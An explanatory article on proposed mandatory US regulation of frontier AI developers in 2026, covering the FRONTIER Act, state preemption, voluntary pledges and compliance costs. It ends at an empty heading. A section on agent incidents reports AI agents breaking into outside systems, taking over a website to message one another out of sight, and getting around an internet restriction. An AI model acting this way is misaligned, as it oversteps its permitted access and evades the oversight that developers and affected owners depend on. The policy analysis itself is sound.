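# Mandatory national regulation of the largest AI developers in the United States

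## What is being proposed, and what law applies to frontier developers today?

Under mandatory national regulation of frontier developers, Congress would place binding safety duties on the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most versions of the proposal would require each company to publish a plan for preventing disasters, let outsiders check its work, and report serious incidents to a federal agency. Today those companies are subject to a handful of state laws and their own voluntary commitments. A federal statute could replace the state laws or add to them. Lawmakers had not agreed on which by 4 December 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

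The leading bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would supervise developers while mostly letting them continue building. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists two proposals that go beyond supervision. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists, and a plan by Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to keep a working means of shutting their systems down. The firm finds support in both parties for the more modest idea of a mandatory safety plan.

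### Training, compute and the frontier

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training searches for good values for these numbers. Software gives the model a fragment of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Engineers then adjust the parameters further through fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers or finished tasks).

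Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Operations are called floating-point when the numbers can have fractional parts and integer when they are whole. Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of fragments of training text, then multiplying the result by about six. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^25. That is just below 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), where most American frontier rules begin.

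A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of a leading AI chip from 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would ideally need about 116 days, but in practice they would take a good deal longer because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At an illustrative rent of $2 to $3 per chip per hour, the ideal 116-day run would cost between $55 million and $85 million. The developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs, data, staff and the computers that serve the finished model to customers. Few organisations can raise that much money, and fewer can raise it every year. The drafters of the FRONTIER Act had companies of great size in mind for its top tier, which starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, together with $5 billion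 in revenue.

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Because a statute needs a measurable threshold, the FRONTIER Act defines the term as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks, so a narrow model for forecasting weather would fall outside the definition no matter how much computation its training used. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by moving work to later stages. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained such a model or begun to train one, so legal duties can arise before it has a product to sell.

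The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run, study or modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests to them over the internet. The difference matters for regulation because one company controls a closed model and can monitor how people use it, add safeguards or withdraw it, while nobody can recall published weights from the computers that already hold them. The FRONTIER Act applies to frontier models of both kinds. Under the Act, a developer must issue a new report if a change to a model, such as the release of its weights, calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report the theft of weights.

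### The harms in view

Frontier rules deal with rare disasters, and the term that sets their reach is "catastrophic risk". In the FRONTIER Act it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and it must come about in one of three ways:

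- The model gives help that the public cannot otherwise get in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or its user.

California's law covers harm on a similar scale. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives examples: a model that generates designs for new biological weapons, one that directs large attacks on power grids or financial systems, or one that carries out harmful actions at scale with no person effectively in charge.

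Because these definitions describe a risk, a developer's duties apply before any harm occurs. The House bill excludes risks from information already available in similar form from sources other than AI models, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Its definition of property excludes losses in share value, so a stock-market crash would not count towards the billion dollars.

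The single-incident requirement excludes many more harms. If criminals used a model to commit a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but the definition would not cover those losses unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. The definition also excludes job losses, discrimination in hiring, invasions of privacy and the effects of chatbots on children. Most everyday arguments about AI concern these issues, which a frontier statute of this kind would leave to other laws. That is defensible because auditing a company's precautions against bioweapons has little in common with policing its treatment of job applicants, but it makes regulating frontier developers a very different project from regulating AI in general.

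### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Any federal statute on a subject that states already regulate raises the question of preemption, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defines as the ability of federal law to supersede state rules on certain issues. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution gives federal law this power, and Congress can choose how much state law to preempt.

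The minimum wage shows how a federal standard can be either a floor or a ceiling on state law. Since 2009, federal law has required most employers to pay at least $7.25 an hour. This is a floor because states can require more, and California requires over twice as much. If Congress instead barred states from requiring more than $7.25, that figure would become a ceiling on state law. California could no longer enforce its higher minimum, although employers could still choose to pay it.

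As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, how outsiders audit or verify their work, and which incidents they report. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for minors, and their control over what state governments buy.

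On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make this clause a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

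A federal floor is harder to apply to safety plans than to wages. A $16 state minimum wage is clearly higher than the federal $7.25, but it is harder to tell whether a state law with faster incident reporting and weaker audits is "more protective" than a federal law with the reverse, and somebody has to decide. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this difficulty about Trahan's outline.

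Congress could also write no preemption clause at all. Federal law would still override a state rule if a company could not obey both, under a doctrine called conflict preemption. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a strong enough federal law could set a common standard and leave direct conflicts to that doctrine. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that another speaker, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, attacked a three-year block on state laws. The three-year limit comes from an earlier draft, which Roll Call covered in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption section of the July bill has no end date.

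### The position in early December 2026

No single federal statute governs the development or use of AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. The federal government does have an executive order, issued on 2 June 2026, that told agencies to set up a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", as Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes. Developers of these models may then give the government access for 30 days before release. An earlier version set the period at 90 days, but the administration shortened it after industry objected. Participation is voluntary, and developers don't need permission to release a model.

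The federal government has some power over frontier developers even without a frontier statute. In June it used an export-control directive to make Anthropic, one of the leading developers, cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, though Slaughter and May note that limits on one of the models remained for organisations outside the United States. Officials were using an export power to address a safety problem, with no published standard for when a model is too dangerous to offer.

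State law goes further. California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. The Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, concerns transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Trump administration has tried to restrain state regulation of AI through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute, and Butler's group disputes that a president or an agency can override state law this way.

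| Subject | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | None for frontier developers | Slaughter and May |
| State statutes | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Slaughter and May; Washington Examiner |
| Federal testing | Access before release, which companies grant voluntarily | Slaughter and May |
| House bill | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced 23 July; not passed, and under revision | Broadband Breakfast |
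| Next Congress | Democratic majorities in both chambers from January 2027 | Lau and colleagues |

The present Congress, the 119th, has little time left. It plans to adjourn before Christmas, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026), and its term ends on 3 January 2027. In the first week of December, AP reported two hearings about the chip designer Nvidia but no vote on a frontier safety bill. Members were also trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, but export limits are a separate matter from the duties of AI developers.

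A bill dies if it has not passed both chambers by the end of a Congress. Its sponsors may introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number, returns to committee and has to gather cosponsors again. Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors for the FRONTIER Act in mid-November. The deadline is a small setback for Trahan, since she is rewriting the bill anyway and her party is about to take control.

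The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, as Lau and colleagues report. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Democrats can use their majorities to decide which bills get hearings and reach the floor, but they cannot make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. President Trump, who resists measures that he thinks would slow the industry, can veto whatever passes. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, up to 31 representatives and 11 senators more than the Democrats have. A federal frontier law in 2027 therefore requires either the president's consent or enough Republican votes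 to override his veto, and supporters would likely have to make concessions on preemption to get either.

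## Why not rely on the companies' voluntary commitments?

Frontier developers already promise much of what a federal law would require. The largest publish safety plans and test their models before release, and in September 2026 six technology companies agreed with the White House to bring in outside auditors. Supporters of a law argue that these promises are not enough. Safety work takes money and time, they say, so a company that does it alone falls behind its rivals, and under that pressure it can take back its promises. They also argue that outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping them.

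### The collective-action argument

The first two steps describe a collective-action problem, in which every member of a group would gain if all cooperated, but each gains more by not cooperating. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between taking care and rushing. A careful developer spends longer on testing and security, so one that rushes reaches customers sooner. The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars, using invented numbers.

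| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 10 |
| A rushes | A earns 10, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If company B takes care, company A earns $10 billion by rushing and $8 billion by taking care. If B rushes, A earns $5 billion by rushing and $3 billion by taking care. A therefore earns $2 billion more by rushing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both rush and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had taken care.

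A promise does not change these numbers. If the government fined companies more than $2 billion for rushing, each would do better by taking care, whatever its rival did. If officials caught only one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion to have the same average effect, so a rule without audits or reports may deter very little.

The table also leaves out people who neither own the company nor buy from it, though they would bear most of the losses in a catastrophe. And a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. For both reasons, even a developer with no rivals would tend to spend less on prevention than the public would want.

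Real developers differ from A and B in some ways that make cooperation easier. They compete for years, so each can answer a rival's restraint with restraint of its own. That only works if each can see what the other is doing, and a developer can observe a rival's product launches far better than its internal precautions. Customers may also reward caution. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a technical lead will matter little if people and institutions don't trust the technology enough to adopt it. If customers rewarded caution strongly enough, it would be the more profitable choice and the problem would disappear.

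Anthropic's conduct suggests that they do not yet reward it that strongly. The company's safety plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to A's reasoning in the table, even though Anthropic supports tighter regulation, as NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* notes. The change also supports the third step of the argument, since Anthropic needed nobody's permission to make it.

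### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The White House obtained the first major set of commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The pledges were a stopgap from the start, because the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

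In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for material each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point only if its own documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

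| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies scored about 53% on average. The top six, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

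The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because even if the other five companies had each met two indicators, the average would have been only about 21%.

A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence, not necessarily that it broke a promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep security details private. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no such models and passed automatically. The study credited Meta with protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety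 groups, although it noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study therefore supports the fourth step of the argument for compulsion much better than the third. Researchers with hundreds of documents could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised, and could not tell how much the companies would have done without any pledge. The study doesn't establish that companies went back on their word.

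The next commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Leading developers pledged to publish safety frameworks that defined the level of risk they would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. But each company set its own limits, and Anthropic's revision of its framework less than two years later showed how easily a company could change them.

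Government policy can be less durable than voluntary commitments. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, while the pledges that Biden's White House had collected stayed in place. A statute is harder to undo than either, because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

### Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord

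The Trump administration also relies on voluntary cooperation in the federal testing arrangement that Executive Order 14409 created in June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to be covered. It provides for 30 days of government access before a developer releases such a model to other "trusted partners". Section 3(c) bars reading these provisions as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

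Newsday (2026) reports that Trump signed the order less than two weeks after postponing a similar one for fear that it could weaken America's technological lead. His worry about rival countries resembles the developers' problem with rival companies. A federal law could solve that problem among American developers, but it would not bind their Chinese rivals.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary testing could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also provided no new money.

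Outsiders cannot judge how serious these gaps are, because the administration has kept the testing framework confidential. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might withhold some details for security reasons, but argued that the public should know the standards and how the process works. They added that Congress needs this information to turn any of the framework into law.

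The arrangement may also not be entirely voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic suspended its two newest models under a government directive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If this is right, the companies already face some compulsion, without published rules setting out what they must do.

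The administration's other main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being its preferred name for AI. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to:

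- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of receiving the reports and making sure that someone fixes the problems.

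These are sensible controls, and an auditor who reports to the board can tell directors things managers might prefer to leave out. But the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass very different audits. The four promises also do not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. Trump called the principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The signatories themselves acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

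At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed on their first deadlines, which are to hire their external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the later date. Semafor still called the accord "nonbinding" after the meeting, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline would not be fined, though it might anger the White House.

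### The agent incidents of 2026

The accord's promise about hacking responded to a problem that several developers found during 2026. AI agents under test or in training had reached other people's computer systems. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to browse websites, run programs and pursue a task through many steps with little supervision.

The most serious known case affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. The evaluator METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. The public learned of the break-in quickly only because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it.

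Disclosure of other cases took longer.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents | Spring 2026 | By 9 September, weeks after company officials learned of it | The Business Times |
| OpenAI agents used more than 10 websites for communications that the company had not sanctioned | Earlier in 2026 | By 9 September | The Business Times |
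| Anthropic models broke into the systems of three companies | During cybersecurity tests | July | The Business Times |
| An Anthropic model broke into an outside system in a fourth case | During testing | 9 September | The Business Times |
| Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department | May to August | By 17 October | MeriTalk |

Most of these details come from a Reuters report that The Business Times published as *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Anthropic's earliest tests took place in April, about three months before the July announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds Meta to the developers whose models reached, or tried to reach, outside systems during testing.

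None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe. Nobody has reported a death, and the twenty unfinished visa forms were a nuisance. The incidents matter because the developers did not intend them and because people outside the companies often could not find out what had happened.

### Would a duty to report have changed the outcome?

A reporting duty would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A company can report only what it knows, and OpenAI seems to have discovered the earlier misuse of the German website late. In early September Reuters reported that company officials had learned of it "weeks ago". If that means August, even an immediate report would have come after the July break-in. A duty to monitor agents closely might have helped more, because someone could have caught the spring incidents as they happened and tightened controls before the summer.

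Reporting would have made more difference afterwards. The owner of the German site could have learned weeks sooner who had taken it over. Other developers could have searched their own records for similar behaviour. The visa applications continued for months, so if Anthropic's staff had noticed the first ones in May, a prompt report to the State Department might have stopped the rest.

How much a reporting duty would achieve depends on which events it covers. If developers had been required to report only incidents that caused mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, they could have kept quiet about every case in the table. Lehane proposes a wider rule. A company would have to notify an affected organisation promptly and in writing if a model got around its security controls without authorisation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.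 This rule would clearly cover the break-ins, but it might not cover agents that filled in a public visa form or left messages for each other on a site where anyone can post.

The administration has also moved towards incident reporting. The task force that Trump created on 4 October told developers to report incidents in its first instructions (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the visa applications in explaining why the group was considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. Democrats in Congress have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues.

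### OpenAI's request for regulation

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules on companies like itself. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for national regulation based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear incident-reporting rules, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently build successive generations of more capable AI. Developers would also have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent or set boundaries. The rules would apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

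Lehane described an alignment evaluation that OpenAI had introduced for its own model, GPT-6 Astra, before wider use inside the company. He did not specifically ask Congress to impose it on everyone, though The Next Web also lists a mandatory alignment evaluation before deployment among OpenAI's demands.

The statement was a change of direction for OpenAI. Lehane endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. NDTV reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills it now supported. Lehane's admission was about the state bills, not every measure on his federal list.

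Lehane did not say what a model would have to be able to do before the rules applied, which agency would enforce them, or what a company would pay for breaking them. He said OpenAI was still working out which incidents, beyond unauthorised intrusions, developers should have to report to the federal government. He wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but proposed none. A bill with high thresholds and low fines would be weak but could still satisfy almost everything in his statement.

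Some critics also doubt OpenAI's motives. The Next Web observes that large developers already do everything on the list, and critics close to the White House argue that such rules would protect the market leaders. Even so, the request is evidence for the collective-action argument. A company in A's position would want a rule that bound both A and B, and Lehane asked for one that would bind OpenAI and its competitors.

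### The case for staying voluntary

One good argument for waiting to regulate is that voluntary commitments can move faster than legislation. The accord's signatories went from a page of principles to dates for audits in about nine weeks. The FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July without passing. Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, developers may release several generations of models and change how they test them.

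Congress can avoid much of this delay by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the method to documents that are easier to change. A law can require a company to maintain a safety plan, follow it and submit to an audit, while the company updates the technical details as often as it needs to. Voluntary standards can also change quickly for the worse, as Anthropic's did when it revised them. The accord's speed is an advantage in the months before any statute could take effect, and Congress can still write its provisions into law later.

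The pauses AI companies made in 2026, which no law required, are better evidence for the voluntary approach. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training and other work with its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access.

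The pauses also weaken the second step of the argument for compulsion. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of restarting its training run, so a short delay did not stop it from staying near the front. The direct expense is also modest. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for two weeks costs about $7 million to $10 million at $2 to $3 per chip per hour, and a company can often use the chips for something else. The table of profits exaggerates the penalty for caution if being cautious means a delay of a few weeks.

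It may describe longer delays quite well. The companies stopped after incidents that had drawn public attention, when continuing would have been embarrassing, and each decided for itself how much to stop and when to resume. Nobody outside the companies could require adequate fixes. OpenAI's pauses in August and September don't show whether it would stop for months if necessary, and Lehane's own request for shared standards on when to slow or stop suggests that he did not want to leave the decision to each company.

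Another objection is that early rules may lock in the wrong practices, and recent history supports it. The White House pledges of 2023 heavily emphasized making products safe before public release. The agent incidents of 2026 happened largely while companies were training and testing models, often before the public could use them. If Congress had copied the pledges into law in 2023, developers might have spent three years perfecting checks at release while the danger moved to an earlier stage. Executive Order 14409 is open to the same criticism, because its 30 days of access come shortly before release.

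This is a strong reason to keep detailed test methods out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, because the voluntary pledges had the same flaw and developers had no duty to report the incidents that would have exposed it. Requirements to monitor, keep records and report are less likely to become obsolete than a particular test, and they give legislators the information needed to correct the rest of the statute.

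Clayton has argued that the United States already has the laws it needs. In September he cited consumer-protection law, product-liability law and the Justice Department, and he rejected a pause in development because other countries would carry on, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A developer whose agents damage someone's systems may well have to pay for it, and the threat of lawsuits encourages care without a new agency. But a victim can sue only after the damage is done and after finding out who caused it. The owner of the German website could not easily find that out while OpenAI kept quiet. Criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, and it is hard to prove that anyone intended what an unsupervised agent did. Clayton's later interest in mandatory reporting suggests that he also sees a gap in existing law.

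Another objection is that officials know too little to regulate such a technical field. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work under the June order, or with what resources. Companies can outbid the government for engineers, and inexperienced inspectors may demand paperwork that doesn't improve safety. But the government needs the same experts for voluntary testing. Under the FRONTIER Act and the Senate bill, independent organisations would do much of the assessment, which would reduce the demands on federal staff. Officials would still need to know enough to recognise a bad audit, and they are unlikely to learn this if developers can choose what to show them.

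## Why regulate only a handful of developers?

One practical reason to keep a frontier law narrow is that a government with few technical experts can inspect five companies far more thoroughly than five hundred. Supporters also argue that dangerous new abilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most on AI, that those companies can afford the extra work, and that a law confined to them leaves start-ups and university laboratories alone. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsors the bill, says that tying coverage to heavy spending on AI research lets smaller companies build products instead of dealing with federal paperwork.

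The best support for the claim about where dangerous abilities first appear comes from cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the most capable models have always been closed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. A law that covered only the biggest spenders would have applied to both. AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber capabilities, so they don't show that skill with biological weapons follows the same pattern.

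The FRONTIER Act also requires more of larger companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and only very large ones would have to pay for continuing assessment by an independent verification organization. A company that has never started training a model above 10^26 operations would have none of these duties.

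### Which companies would a frontier law cover?

The available lists of covered developers come mostly from commentators. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, puts the FRONTIER Act's top tier at "roughly five companies" without naming them. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*, a software vendor's guide, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as targets of California's law, along with "a handful of others".

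Companies' agreements with the federal government also suggest which developers would be regulated. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release. Meta and Nvidia are not on that list, but both signed the White House accord in September. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have made both agreements, so they are the safest guesses, followed by Meta and Microsoft.

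These are still guesses, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates it from outside, puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, and labels both figures speculative. If they are right, Grok 4 made xAI a frontier developer, but OpenAI would qualify only if it had trained a model with more compute than GPT-5. The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large and very large developers, which would partly settle who is covered. California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when it reviews the definitions in the state's law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

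### Do such rules protect the market leaders?

Critics close to the White House who say that such rules protect the market leaders also accuse those companies of lobbying to raise smaller competitors' costs, NDTV reported. The critics are claiming both that the cost of compliance keeps new companies out and that the leaders support regulation for that reason. Either claim could be true without the other.

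The economic claim rests on compliance costs that hardly vary with company size. A company needs a safety plan, people to maintain it, monitoring software and an auditor whether it has 200 employees or 20,000. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, says this could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He was responding to OpenAI's request in August that California require developers to monitor models during training and testing. He expects the staff, internal policies and review committees to slow development as well as cost money. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

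Public estimates of the cost to a developer are scarce. OpenAI has said that its recent security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power, but it gave no dollar figure. A trade group's much-quoted estimate of $600 billion is for what the federal government would gain through 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws, not for the cost to developers. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

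Suppose, for illustration, that a safety framework, a yearly audit and the staff to run them cost $10 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's large tier starts at $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, or about $333 million a year. Compliance would add about 3% to the spending of a company at that threshold, but only 0.1% for a company that spends $10 billion a year. That is a real disadvantage for the smaller company, though an extra 3% would probably not stop anyone who could raise the first $1 billion. A start-up with a budget of $5 million could not afford to comply, but the requirements would not apply to it.

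The size exemption is the main reply to the moat argument, because it puts costs on the leaders that most of their rivals escape and so makes competing with them slightly easier. Kimura's worry has more force if California or Congress later extends the duties to smaller companies. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so any extension would take a new act of Congress. A growing company might still stay just below a threshold to avoid the next set of duties, and fear of a sudden jump in obligations could discourage investment in the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

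The claim about motives is harder to test, and the record is mixed. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, though it would have had reason to support the bill if it saw frontier rules as protection. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). OpenAI asked for stricter rules only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By then, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, it also had regulators and investors to reassure.

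Self-interest could still explain part of the change. By August 2026 OpenAI had already paid for new monitoring and security, so a rule requiring them would cost it little and cost its less careful rivals much more. CSIS finds a similar pattern in the states, where the bills that became law mostly follow what the companies already do. But a rule that helps its sponsor can still be a good one, and Kimura himself allows that OpenAI might gain an advantage and that the protections might also be necessary.

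### How long does a rule for the leaders cover a new ability?

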